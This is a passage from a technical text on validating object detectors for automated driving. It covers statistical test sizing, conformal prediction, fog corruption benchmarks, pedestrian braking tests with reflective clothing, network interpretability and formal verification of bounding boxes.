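Patel and Jung show how much the choice of what counts as one trial affects whether a test is conclusive. They tested a lidar detector for cars on KITTI and nuScenes, using a threshold that rejects uncertain boxes to limit the share of wrong ones. They selected the threshold under one condition, such as clear weather, and tested whether it still met the limit under another, such as rain. Of 240 tests, 168 were conclusive when they counted each frame as a trial, but only five were when they counted each recorded sequence as one.

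For a limit of 1%, they calculate that the developers need at least 299 independent sequences to select the threshold and 368 more to test it. The nuScenes validation set has 150 sequences, and these may not be fully independent, since some come from the same drive and share the day and the weather.

### Separate results for each condition

Suppose a test of 1,000 signs includes ten in thick fog. A detector that misses all ten, and ten of the other 990, has a miss rate of 2% with an upper limit of 2.9%. It meets a requirement for a maximum miss rate of 5% despite detecting none of the signs in thick fog.

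Reporting a rate for each condition exposes this, but each rate then needs its own sample. Herd and colleagues measured the 23% recall for people in fog at dawn or dusk on 22 people, so its exact 95% confidence interval runs from 8% to 45%. Testing 59 different stop signs in each of Hawkins's 1,728 combinations would take 101,952 signs. Developers therefore have to test broader groups, such as levels of fog, and should choose them before they see the results.

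A general quality score can't replace these separate tests. When Patel and Jung used a clear-weather threshold in rain, the average share of wrong boxes per frame rose from 9% to 17%. Yet the usual measure of how well the uncertainty values separate right boxes from wrong ones rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856. The rainy scenes had more wrong boxes, spread differently over the frames, and the measure is insensitive to both changes. These scenes also differed in location and traffic, so rain may not be the only cause.

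When a detector is tested in many conditions, it can pass in some of them by luck. If it misses slightly more than 5% of signs in each of 20 conditions, it has up to a 63% chance of passing a 59-sign test in at least one. Developers who then narrow the operational design domain to the conditions that passed would be relying on a false result. Patel and Jung recommend dividing δ by the number of results an argument relies on. For 20 conditions, this raises the requirement from 59 signs to 117 in each. The correction is unnecessary if the safety case requires every condition to pass, because a single bad condition has at most a 5% chance of passing.

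### Testing again after a failure

The confidence level applies to a test whose length and pass mark were fixed beforehand. Suppose engineers plan to test 59 signs, see one miss, and extend the test to 93 signs because one miss in 93 would also have been acceptable. A detector with a 5% miss rate then has a 7.5% chance of passing instead of 4.8%, and each further extension raises that chance. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* rules out such extensions for this reason. If a hazardous event occurs, the test has failed, and the developers may have to modify the system and start a new test.

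Testing each new version on the same images causes a similar problem. If ten inadequate versions were each tested on fresh images with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be about 40%. Results on a shared test set are correlated, so luck may matter less, but the developers can look at the missed signs and train the next version on similar ones. The test set then gradually becomes training data, and the formulas no longer apply to it.

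An independent team can prevent this by keeping the images secret and reporting only "pass" or "fail". If the developers allow for ten attempts in advance, dividing δ by ten is enough, and the zero-miss test grows from 59 signs to 104. This works because the developers learn nothing from the test except that the earlier versions failed. Once they have seen which signs the detector missed, they need new test signs.

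### Conformal prediction for the position of a box

The tests so far accept or reject a finished detector. Conformal prediction instead adjusts the detector's output until it reaches a chosen error rate on held-out data. For the position of a stop sign, with a target of 90%, it works like this:

1. Set aside 99 labelled images, each with a different sign, that played no part in training.
2. For each sign, measure how many pixels the predicted box must grow on every side to contain the true box.
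3. Sort these 99 numbers and take the 90th smallest as the margin.
4. In operation, enlarge every predicted box by that margin.

A new sign adds a hundredth number. If all orderings of the 100 numbers are equally likely, the new one has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the enlarged box contains the sign. The assumption that all orderings are equally likely is called exchangeability, and it holds for independent random draws from the same conditions. The argument does not depend on how the network works or how good it is, because a poor network gets a larger margin.

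A large margin can distort distance estimates. If a sign 80 metres away is 20 pixels wide and the margin is 4 pixels on each side, the enlarged box is 28 pixels wide. A car that estimates distance from the width of the enlarged box would place the sign at 57 metres. The enlarged box is an outer limit for the sign's position and should not replace the estimate of its size.

### Conformal prediction for missed signs

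A margin can't help if the detector reports no box at all. Conformal risk control addresses this by calibrating the confidence threshold. For each calibration image, the developers calculate a loss, such as the share of its signs that the detector misses. They then choose the highest threshold for which:

(total loss over n images + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

Here α is the permitted average miss rate, and the added 1 assumes that the detector will miss every sign in the next image.

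*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) extends this to a detector's three outputs. Its method, SeqCRC, first calibrates the confidence threshold, then separately calibrates a margin for the boxes and a list of possible classes for each box. These later steps depend on the threshold, which was chosen on the same images, so the method calculates two thresholds to keep the guarantee valid without a second calibration set. The detector uses the cautious one in operation, and the method uses the slightly more optimistic one only to calibrate the margin and the class list.

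The method was calibrated on 2,500 COCO images and tested on another 2,500. With the detector DETR and a permitted joint error of 10% for position and class, the best settings kept the measured error at or below 10%. These settings lengthened the sides of the boxes by about 6% on average and usually listed a single class. To meet a 2% limit in the confidence step, the detector had to keep between 19 and 26 boxes per image. Other settings produced boxes as large as the whole image.

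The 2% is weaker than it sounds because the loss in that step only compares the number of boxes with the number of objects. Two boxes on one sign and none on another would count as no error. The position step then checks how well the boxes cover the objects, but several objects may share one box. The guarantee also does not cover false alarms, and depends on the labels. Andéol and colleagues warn that inconsistent labels can force corrections so large that the output is useless.

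In *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems*, Bao, Min and colleagues (2026) calibrate how many boxes an object detector reports. Their detector, YOLOv11n, returned up to 100 boxes per image, ranked by confidence. The method shortens this list so that, for 90% of objects, a remaining box has the right class and covers at least 60% of the object's area. They used 3,205 COCO images of pedestrians, vehicles and traffic-related objects, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

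| Method | Objects covered | Mean boxes kept |
|---|---|---|
| New method, same cut-off rule for all images | 90.0% | 12.4 |
| New method, adjusted to each image | 90.0% | 17.3 |
| Baseline, same cut-off rule for all images | 95.2% | 82.8 |
| Baseline, adjusted to each image | 95.1% | 50.1 |

The baseline keeps more boxes because it guards against errors at every possible list length, including lengths that would not affect the result. The new method calibrates only what the guarantee requires. Its theorem assumes exchangeable units, and the experiment treats each object as a unit. But objects in one photograph share the same light and weather, much as frames of one sign do, so the assumption holds only approximately.

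### What the conformal guarantee averages over

Conformal risk control bounds the miss rate averaged over new images and over all the calibration sets the developers might have drawn. With 1,000 calibration images of one sign each and α = 5%, it accepts a threshold that misses 49 signs, while the exact binomial limit allowed only 38. The difference matters to a safety reviewer, who approves one detector based on a single calibration set that may be unrepresentative.

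*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) reports that, in an experiment on COCO, the standard method exceeded its target in about 48% of random splits. The loss also penalized long lists of boxes, which breaks a condition of the standard theorem, and chance in the test halves contributed too. But a method that keeps its average error just below a limit will often exceed that limit in a single run. For a contract, a better choice is Learn then Test, the method Patel and Jung use, which needs more data but keeps the error below the limit with a stated probability, such as 95%.

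A stated detection rate also averages over conditions such as weather and time of day. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, calibrated the detector YOLOv8x to miss at most 20% of objects. Using one threshold for all weather gave a miss rate of 25.1% in fog. On another dataset, a threshold calibrated on clear days gave a miss rate of 28% to 36% at night. Calibrating separately for each condition brought the miss rate back within 20%, but at night it produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. The car would also have to identify the current condition, and the camera-based weather estimators they tried could not isolate fog.

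Exchangeability is therefore the assumption to question first. It fails if the car meets more fog than the calibration images contain, or if the calibration set contains many frames of the same few signs. It can also fail because of the system's own actions. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, apply conformal prediction to the camera of a taxiing aircraft and permit a steering action only if it is safe for every position in the predicted set. This rule affects where the aircraft goes and so which images the camera takes, which means a guarantee calibrated on images from another controller's runs may not hold.

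### Weighting the results by an operating profile

Developers can calculate a single miss rate for the road by weighting the miss rate in each condition by that condition's share of driving, as Herd and colleagues do. These shares make up the operating profile.

In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026), two testers test a classifier that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94%, while the other uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Weighting the results by the ratio of cats to dogs in Germany gives 90.7% for both tests.

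Weighting corrects the average but affects its precision. In the earlier fog example, the detector missed 2%, 4%, 10% and 40% of signs in no, low, medium and high fog, and the weighted rate was 2.7%. Two tests of 1,000 signs would estimate it as follows:

| Test set | 95% margin, overall rate | 95% margin, high fog |
|---|---|---|
| 250 signs per fog level | ±1.6 points | ±6 points |
| Signs in road proportions | ±1.0 point | ±30 points |

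The balanced set estimates the overall rate only about as precisely as 410 randomly drawn signs would. It is still the better choice if the contract has a separate limit for fog.

The share of driving in each condition is uncertain too. If high fog makes up 3% of driving instead of 1%, the same detector's overall miss rate rises from 2.7% to 3.5%. Developers can avoid relying on these shares by making the detector meet the miss-rate limit in every condition, which keeps the overall rate within the limit for any mix of conditions.

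That reasoning requires the signs within a condition to resemble those on the road. Wiesbrock proposes dividing conditions further until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each group, but admits that this can hardly be done systematically. "Half hidden", for example, may be too coarse a group. Burton and colleagues examined a pedestrian network's internal responses and found ten that were active for 80% to 85% of people whose lower body was visible. When they masked the lower half, the figure fell to between 5% and 25%. The network may therefore miss people with hidden legs and people with hidden heads at different rates, in which case a single miss rate for half-hidden people would depend on the mix of the two.

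### Whether prior evidence can replace miles

A confidence of 95% means that a detector whose miss rate is above the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time. A detector that passes does not necessarily have a 95% probability of being within the limit, because that probability also depends on what was known before the test. Bayesian methods express this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over possible miss rates, and update it with the test results.

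A prior that treats all miss rates as equally likely barely changes the number of test signs needed. Showing a miss rate below 0.1% with 95% probability then takes 2,994 signs without a miss instead of 2,995. An informative prior can reduce the number much more. For example, if an earlier version of the detector found 2,000 signs without a miss and the engineers count these in full, the new version needs only 994. If they count them at half weight, it needs 1,994. The engineers must judge the weight by how similar the versions are, and retraining can make a network worse on signs it used to find.

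Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less prior knowledge. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) describes it as starting from partial knowledge, considering every prior consistent with it, and reporting the most pessimistic result. Suppose engineers believe with probability θ that the miss rate is at most ε, and want to show that it is at most p. In the worst case, a good detector has a miss rate of exactly ε and a bad one is only just above p. After n signs without a miss, the probability that the detector is good is at least:

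θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ (θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ)

If p is 1 in 1,000 and ε is 1 in 10,000, engineers who are 90% sure beforehand need 830 signs to reach 95% confidence. If they are only 50% sure, they need 3,270, which is more than the ordinary test requires.

The argument for using priors is that testing without them is often impractical and wastes evidence from simulations and earlier versions. Nobody can test three million independent signs for every software update. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* also points out that the classical bounds required by various standards may give less confidence than desired when data are scarce.

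The objection is that the result then depends mostly on the prior. In the example, starting with 90% belief instead of 50% reduces the number of signs to test by 2,440, but the test can't show whether the 90% was justified. For very rare failures, the result may be little more than the engineers' initial opinion.

How much weight a prior deserves depends on where it comes from. Results for the same detector in the same conditions are more test data, and simulation results deserve some weight if the simulation has correctly predicted road results before. A prior based on a careful development process has much weaker support, because nobody has established how often careful processes produce detectors that miss fewer than one sign in 10,000. Engineers who use such a prior should also report the result for a 50% prior, so that a reviewer can see how many of the missing test miles their prior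 replaces.

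## Controlled tests of robustness

A random sample of signs shows how often the detector fails, but rarely why. Suppose it misses 4% of signs in clear recordings and 12% in foggy ones. The foggy recordings may also come from darker mornings or narrower roads, so fog may cause only part of the difference. A controlled test changes one thing in the input, such as fog density, keeps everything else the same, and measures how detection changes.

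Testing the same signs twice also gives a more precise estimate. Suppose the detector misses 40 of 1,000 signs in clear images and 70 after engineers add fog, because it now misses 35 signs it had detected and detects five it had missed. The miss rate rises by 3 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of ±1.2 points. With a separate sample of 1,000 signs for each condition, the margin would be ±2.0 points.

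A robustness guarantee has to specify the perturbation (the change to the input), its range and the permitted loss. For example, it might say that fog with a visibility of 100 metres or more raises the miss rate by at most two percentage points. If e is the level of the perturbation, E the end of its range and L the permitted loss, then:

for every e from 0 to E: miss rate at e ≤ miss rate at 0 + L

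Like the requirements based on human sight, this one needs an absolute limit. The stop-sign example has only an absolute limit, the mAP of 0.90.

### What a haze level of 0.5 means in metres

Hawkins reports that the selected stop-sign model kept the required mAP up to a haze level of 0.5. The developers used DeepCert, a method that Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced in a paper of the same name. It mixes every pixel with a fog colour:

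new pixel = (1 − ε) × old pixel + ε × fog colour

A level ε of 0 leaves the image unchanged, 0.5 halves its contrast, and 1 turns it into a solid colour. The level has no unit, whereas an operational design domain would limit fog in metres of visibility.

Koschmieder's law, the standard optical model of fog, supplies the conversion. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, use it to add fog to simulated driving scenes. An object at distance d keeps a share t of its contrast, which depends on the density β of the fog:

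t = exp(−β × d)

visibility = ln(20) ÷ β

Visibility here is the distance at which an object keeps 5% of its contrast. Setting t equal to 1 − ε gives the haze level that matches each visibility:

| Visibility | Haze level, sign at 20 m | Sign at 60 m | Sign at 80 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 346 m | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 200 m | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| 165 m | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| 100 m | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
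| 50 m | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

For a sign 80 metres away, a haze level of 0.5 therefore means a visibility of about 346 metres. That is thinner than the lightest fog in FogDrive, which has a visibility of 165 metres. The robustness requirement also covers "medium" and "high" fog. If "high" means a visibility of 100 metres, the test would have to reach a haze level of 0.91 to cover the most distant signs. The developers can either extend the test or limit the operational design domain to the fog they tested.

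The conversion is approximate because image files do not store brightness in exact proportion to light. The haze filter fades near and distant signs equally, whereas real fog fades distant signs more. *AegisBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding people in aerial images, cites earlier work in which corruptions that accounted for the scene's geometry exposed failures that uniform filters missed.

### A method built for classifiers

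Paterson and colleagues built DeepCert for image classifiers. Their traffic-sign networks classified 32-by-32-pixel images into seven speed limits and had no class for stop signs. The images were already cropped to the sign, so the networks didn't have to locate it. Their score is accuracy, whereas the stop-sign requirement is an mAP.

Developers could adapt the method by running the detector on whole hazy frames and counting missed signs and false boxes, but Hawkins does not describe such an adaptation. The selected model is also named "Model 3b", and one of the DeepCert classifiers is model 3B. This may be a coincidence, but a reviewer should ask for the results behind the curve and check that they come from the detector.

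DeepCert can miss the lowest level at which an image fails because it looks for that level by binary search. It tries 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the result, and continues until the interval is narrower than 0.002. This works only if an image that fails at one level also fails at every higher level. Paterson and colleagues found an exception in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. A network recognized a truck up to a haze level of 0.05, classified it as a car between 0.07 and 0.15, recognized it again from 0.18 and failed again at 0.365. The binary search returned 0.365. A mathematical check of the whole range found the earlier failure, and testing in steps of 0.02 would have found it too.

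A network can also appear robust because the class it defaults to happens to be correct. Accuracy on one class of speed-limit sign held at almost any haze level because the two strongest networks both assign a solid-colour image to that class. A detector with the same tendency would report nonexistent signs in thick fog, so the haze test also needs frames without a sign.

Robustness to one perturbation is little evidence of robustness to another. Model 3A was more accurate than 3B over most of the haze range, but 3B was better when the researchers changed the contrast. A safety case that includes only haze tests has no evidence about glare or a dirty lens.

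### Losses in current benchmarks

Corruption benchmarks apply a fixed set of perturbations at several levels of severity and compare the scores of different models. Average scores usually fall smoothly as severity increases. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026), the mAP of three YOLO detectors and RT-DETR fell steadily as mixed corruptions on COCO images became more severe. Even when the average falls smoothly, individual images can fail, recover and fail again, like the truck.

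The severity levels seldom have physical units. *RESBev* (2026), which tests networks that combine six camera views, darkens images by multiplying their brightness by 0.85, 0.325 and 0.3, so its second and third levels are almost the same. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025), a driving benchmark, uses a 50% grey mask for its hardest fog setting. These settings are adequate for comparing models, but nobody can check them against a contract that limits fog by visibility in metres or darkness in lux.

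FogDrive does have such units. Panwar and colleagues rendered the same scenes in clear air and at three visibilities, then tested the detector YOLOv8-m on 7,188 frames per level. One version had been trained only on clear images. For comparison, they trained a separate one for each fog level.

| Visibility | mAP, clear training | Precision, clear training | Recall, clear training | Recall, fog training |
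|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.692 | 81% | 62% | – |
| 165 m | 0.561 | 82% | 56% | 64% |
| 100 m | 0.459 | 78% | 44% | 67% |
| 50 m | 0.272 | 69% | 25% | 59% |

The detector trained on clear images lost between 19% and 61% of its mAP in fog. In the densest fog it missed three in four vehicles, though two thirds of the boxes it reported were correct. Training on fog recovered most of the loss, so the loss was due as much to the training set as to the fog. The labels extend to 100 metres, so some vehicles in the fog with 50-metre visibility were almost invisible to any camera. A guarantee for that fog should cover only objects within a shorter distance, and the car should drive slowly enough to stop within that distance.

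Removing fog from the image before detection helped less. Panwar and colleagues tried several methods, and the one whose output was most similar to the clear image did not give the best detection. Engineers therefore can't infer the miss rate from how much a perturbation changes the image.

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC, a dataset recorded in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. The table gives the range of drops in score across the detectors, relative to their scores on clear BDD100K images.

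| Condition | Loss of mAP, four classes | Loss of average precision, people |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0–3% | 9–13% |
| Rain | 19–35% | 21–27% |
| Snow | 16–24% | 1–11% |
| Night | 50–63% | 35–49% |

The clear images and the bad-weather images come from different datasets, so this is not a controlled test. One detector scored slightly higher in fog (0.688) than in clear weather (0.682), which suggests that the foggy scenes were easier in other ways. ACDC also contains clear images of matching scenes, which would have made a better baseline.

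The overall night figure also depends heavily on two rare classes. The night set contains only 57 buses and 22 trucks, but each class counts as much in the mAP as the 2,000 cars. For cars alone, the loss at night was 22% to 34%. The loss for people, based on 829 examples, is more informative. YOLO11m found 55% of people in clear daylight and 36% at night, while its precision hardly changed (75% and 74%).

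Confidence scores gave no indication of these misses. Mahin and colleagues compared the YOLO detectors' confidence with the share of boxes that were correct, and the average gap stayed below 0.03 in every condition. This measure includes only the boxes a detector reports, so a person the detector misses does not affect it.

Mahin and colleagues attribute the differences between classes partly to object size, but at night and in rain, detection worsened more for buses than for people, even though buses are larger. Buses were also rare in training, with 2,732 examples against 139,549 cars, so size and rarity may both matter. To test size alone, engineers could shrink the same pedestrian to several heights in pixels and measure the miss rate at each.

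Age needs a similar comparison. At 40 metres, a child 1.1 metres tall is 55 pixels high in a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, and an adult 1.75 metres tall is 88 pixels high. If a detector misses more children than adults at that distance, it may simply be missing small figures. Comparing children at 40 metres with adults at 64 metres, where the adults are also 55 pixels high, would show whether body shape or movement adds to the problem. Mahin and colleagues put everyone in one class, "person", so their results don't show whether it does.

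### Whether simulated weather predicts real weather

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compares the scores of many segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel, on 15 simulated corruptions and on ACDC. Across networks, the correlation was 0.76 for the average of all corruptions and 0.87 between simulated and real snow.

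Simulated fog predicted the results in real fog poorly (0.35). Simulated frost, which overlays a picture of ice crystals, predicted them better (0.68). Simulated brightness changes predicted the results at night poorly (0.27), because real night scenes also contain headlights, deep shadows and sensor noise.

Even a high correlation would not verify a guarantee. If every network lost 5 points in simulated snow and 25 in real snow, the correlation could be perfect. The simulation would rank the networks correctly but greatly understate the loss. Agnihotri and colleagues also chose the middle severity level because level 1 was too weak and level 5 too strong for a useful comparison, but a contract has to cover every severity its assumptions allow. Their conclusion that simulation is a reliable proxy therefore applies to comparing networks. It also holds less well for fog and darkness than for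 snow.

Real images are still needed even as simulation improves. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) simulated fog by estimating the depth of each scene and correcting the unnatural colour tints of earlier methods. People preferred its images to those of an established method in 93% of 440 comparisons. But at the usual learning rate, detectors trained on this fog and then on real fog did worse than detectors trained only on real fog. With a learning rate ten times higher, they did better, by up to 0.012 mAP. The networks had apparently learned details of the simulated fog that human viewers did not notice.

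The stop-sign developers could check their haze filter, like synthetic rain, by comparing misses on real and simulated images of the same signs. They would need to measure the visibility of the real fog. Real data of this kind exists for other objects. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) uses 442 recordings of real fog with visibilities of 20 to 100 metres, as well as simulated corruptions.

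### Reflective clothing

Engineers can also run controlled tests on the road by changing the object instead of the image. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) tested automatic braking in three 2023 cars (*High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*, 2025). Each car drove at 25 mph toward an adult-sized dummy crossing the road at night. The researchers varied the dummy's clothing and the street lighting. The table shows the average speed reduction with low beams at 0, 10 and 20 lux of added light.

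| Clothing | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0%, 9%, 39% | 30%, 31%, 84% |
| White | 0%, 95%, 62% | 38%, 33%, 32% |
| Reflective jacket | 0%, 0%, 0% | 53%, 58%, 62% |
| Black with reflective strips | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% |

The third car, a Subaru Forester, stopped before reaching the dummy in every run but one. In that run, the dummy wore reflective strips, and the car slowed by more than 80%. The strips ran along the limbs and joints, as on road workers' clothing, because this pattern helps drivers recognize a moving person. A requirement based on human sight, like the one Hu and colleagues proposed, would probably not have led engineers to test the strips, because they make people easier for humans to see.

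The effects of clothing and light also depend on each other. More light helped the Mazda when the dummy wore black, but not when it wore white. The Honda braked much harder for the dummy in white at 10 lux than at 0 or 20, so testing only at 0 and 20 lux would have missed its best result, and could miss the worst result in another car.

IIHS tested whole cars and could not determine why two of them failed. The camera network may have missed the dummy, or another part of the system may have discarded a correct detection. The manufacturers could find out by recording the detector's output during the same runs.

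The American Automobile Association repeated the comparison with newer cars and standard high-visibility workwear in *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). It ran each test five times. In daylight the workwear did no harm. At night, the results differed by car:

| Car | Collisions avoided, ordinary clothing | Collisions avoided, high-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|
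| Honda Accord | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Across all four cars, avoidance rose slightly with the workwear, from 12 of 20 runs to 13, although the Accord neither warned nor braked in any of its workwear runs. Five runs per car are too few to measure a rate, since a car that avoids 40% of collisions still has an 8% chance of hitting the dummy five times in a row. But the two studies together give good reason to test reflective clothing separately on every system. Neither study tested a child-sized dummy in reflective clothing. Stop signs are reflective too, and the stop-sign example's list of conditions does not include a sign that shines in the car's own headlights.

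### What masking the legs revealed

Braking tests and error counts do not identify the cause of a failure. In the masking study mentioned earlier, Burton and colleagues looked for causes inside a pedestrian network. Each layer of such a network computes maps, called channels, that show where in the image a learned pattern occurs. The researchers used a visualization method to trace channels back to the pixels that activate them, and selected channels that responded to the lower body.

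They then masked the lower half of every detected pedestrian in 383 images from Munich. They counted a channel as active if its average value in the lower half of the pedestrian's box exceeded its average over the whole image. The channel that changed most, of the ten they list, was active for 84.6% of pedestrians before masking and 5% afterwards.

This shows that the channel responds to visible legs or something that usually accompanies them, such as shoes or a shadow on the ground. It does not show that the network needs legs to find a person, because other channels may respond to heads and shoulders. The study reports activations and no change in the miss rate. The activations were also likely to fall, since the researchers had chosen channels that responded to the part they then covered.

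The finding does justify further tests. Engineers could mask the lower half of 1,000 pedestrians and then, separately, the upper half. If the detector misses 30% with the lower half masked and 8% with the upper half masked, it depends more on the lower body. They could also run the detector on unmasked images with the selected channels set to zero and count the additional misses. A large increase would show that the channels affect detection, especially if zeroing the same number of randomly chosen channels has little effect.

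Such a result would confirm that "half hidden" is too coarse a condition. The contract would need a separate limit for each half, and the developers would collect more images of people behind parked cars and pushchairs. For the stop sign, they could cover the word, the rim and the post in turn. A detector that fails without the post has probably learned to rely on how signs are usually mounted, and may miss one on a wall.

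Burton and colleagues argue that counting misses among half-hidden people would not have revealed this sensitivity. They also point out that a test set probably shares the training set's biases. If nearly everyone in both sets has visible legs, a detector that depends on legs will pass the test, and inspecting its channels may give the first sign of trouble.

### Objections to heat maps as safety evidence

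A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected the network's output, but it doesn't show which features of those parts mattered. If the map for a stop sign highlights the octagon, the network may be responding to the red colour rather than the shape. It could then also mistake a red balloon for a stop sign.

Plausible maps can also mislead because some methods tend to highlight edges and strong contrasts, which a person would find important too. Developers can check for this by replacing the network's weights with random numbers and redrawing the map. If the new map looks much the same as the original, the original contains little information about what the network learned.

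A heat map also has no obvious pass mark. A reviewer who sees 20 convincing maps doesn't know how many unconvincing ones the developers left out, or how a convincing map relates to the miss rate. Inspecting channels has the same problem, because a network has thousands of them, and one that responds to legs may also respond to lamp posts. Missed signs are again the hardest to examine, because they have no predicted box.

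Explanations are therefore weak evidence that a guarantee holds, but they can give strong reason to doubt it. If a map suggests that the detector relies on the post, the safety case should cite the measured miss rate for signs without posts, which remains valid even if the map is wrong.

### Searching for the worst case

The benchmarks above average over many images at fixed severity levels. A worst-case search instead looks for any permitted change that makes the detector miss a particular sign. It might start with light fog and a small patch of dirt, then keep adjusting both to lower the detector's confidence. This puts into practice the counterexample formula that Burton and colleagues derived from the contract.

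The two kinds of test can give very different numbers for the same detector. Suppose it misses each sign in 0.1% of permitted combinations of fog and dirt. An average-case test gives a miss rate of 0.1%. A search that tries 1,000 random combinations per sign finds at least one failure for 63% of signs, and a directed search would probably find more. The 63% does not measure how often a car would miss a sign, because the search was designed to find failures.

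Which result matters more depends on how the condition arises. Fog changes from day to day, so an average weighted by visibility is a reasonable estimate of the risk. Dirt on a sign may stay for months, and every car with the same detector will then fail at the same junction. An attacker who puts stickers on a sign will choose a pattern that makes the detector fail.

The search must also use realistic changes. Much research on worst cases lets every pixel change independently by a tiny amount, but a network chosen for its resistance to such changes may be worse in haze. Paterson and colleagues compared the two kinds of robustness. For one image of a speed-limit sign, network 1B withstood pixel changes three times as large as network 1A did, but failed at a haze level of 0.53, while 1A lasted until 0.62.

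A single failure does not refute a guarantee for 95% of inputs, though it may reveal a group of signs that needs its own test. If the search finds no failures, the safety case should state how many combinations the search tried and over what range, because only a proof over the whole range can rule out a failure between the tested combinations.

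## What can be proved about the trained network

Formal verification proves a statement about every input in a stated set, including inputs not covered by any test or search. For the stop-sign detector, the set could be one photograph at every haze level from 0 to 0.5, and the statement could be that the predicted box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true one. This is the strict form of the contract, with the assumption A narrowed to that set. Because this form allows no exceptions, it doesn't require a distribution over inputs.

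### Pushing a range of inputs through the network

A network is a long chain of simple calculations. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and, in the most common design, replaces a negative sum with zero. A verifier does the same calculations with ranges instead of single numbers.

Suppose a pixel's brightness x can be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. One neuron computes 2x, another computes x, and the output is the difference between them. Interval arithmetic gives 2x a range of 0.8 to 1.2 and x a range of 0.4 to 0.6, so it puts the output between 0.2 and 0.8. These limits are correct but too wide, because the output equals x, which stays between 0.4 and 0.6. If the detector reports a sign whenever the output exceeds 0.3, it reports one for every permitted x, but interval arithmetic can't prove this because its lower limit is 0.2.

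The intervals are too wide because they ignore that both neurons depend on the same pixel. Linear bounds preserve this dependence by carrying formulas such as 2x and x through the network, and here they give the exact answer. Replacing negative sums with zero is harder to handle because the graph of that step has a kink. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes the usual solution, which encloses the graph between two straight lines. If a neuron's sum z lies between −1 and 1, its output is at most (z + 1) ÷ 2 and at least α × z, for any α from 0 to 1. At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the upper line allows 0.5. This slack builds up from layer to layer, and the verifier adjusts α for each neuron to reduce it.

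A verifier can remove the slack by treating z < 0 and z ≥ 0 as separate cases, since the graph is straight in each. But 30 such neurons have over a billion combinations of cases, and a detector can have millions of neurons. Practical tools therefore split one neuron at a time, and only where the linear bounds are still too wide.

### When a proof attempt fails

*From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) calls a verification method sound if it confirms a property only when the property is true, and complete if it confirms every true property. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete. In the example, it failed to prove that the output was above 0.3, but this did not mean that the output could fall to 0.2.

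A verifier needs a counterexample to show that a property is false, so each attempt ends in a proof, a counterexample or "unknown", which includes timeouts. If a safety case reports that 80% of images passed verification, the other 20% may be known failures or unresolved cases, and the developers should report the number of each.

### Bounding the overlap of two boxes

A detector's output is harder to verify than a classifier's, because a slightly displaced box may still be acceptable. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024), from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, handles this in two steps. An existing verifier first calculates a range for each of the box's four coordinates. The paper's own method then finds the lowest IoU that any box within those ranges could have.

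Suppose the true box runs from (10, 10) to (20, 20), and the verifier has shown that each predicted coordinate is within 1 of its true value. Plain interval arithmetic works through the IoU formula one operation at a time:

- The predicted box has an area between 8 × 8 = 64 and 12 × 12 = 144.
- Its overlap with the true box is between 64 and 100.
- The area the two boxes cover together is at most 100 + 144 − 64 = 180.
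- The IoU is therefore at least 64 ÷ 180 = 0.36.

This bound combines the overlap of the smallest possible box with the area of the largest, and no single box has both. Cohen and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that moving any one coordinate closer to its true value never lowers the IoU, whatever the other three are. The lowest IoU therefore occurs when every coordinate is at one end of its range, which leaves 16 combinations to check. The worst is the box from (11, 11) to (19, 19), with an IoU of 64 ÷ 100 = 0.64. A box from (9, 9) to (21, 21) has an IoU of 0.69, and one shifted by 1 along both axes has 0.68.

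With a threshold of 0.5, only the corner cases give a proof. The 0.64 is exact for the given ranges but may be pessimistic for the network, since the four coordinates may never reach their worst values together.

Like mAP, a bound on IoU doesn't prove that the 1.2-metre position requirement is met. The predicted box here may be 8 to 12 pixels wide, so the estimated distance to a sign 80 metres away could be anywhere from 67 to 100 metres.

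### Tests on 40 runway images

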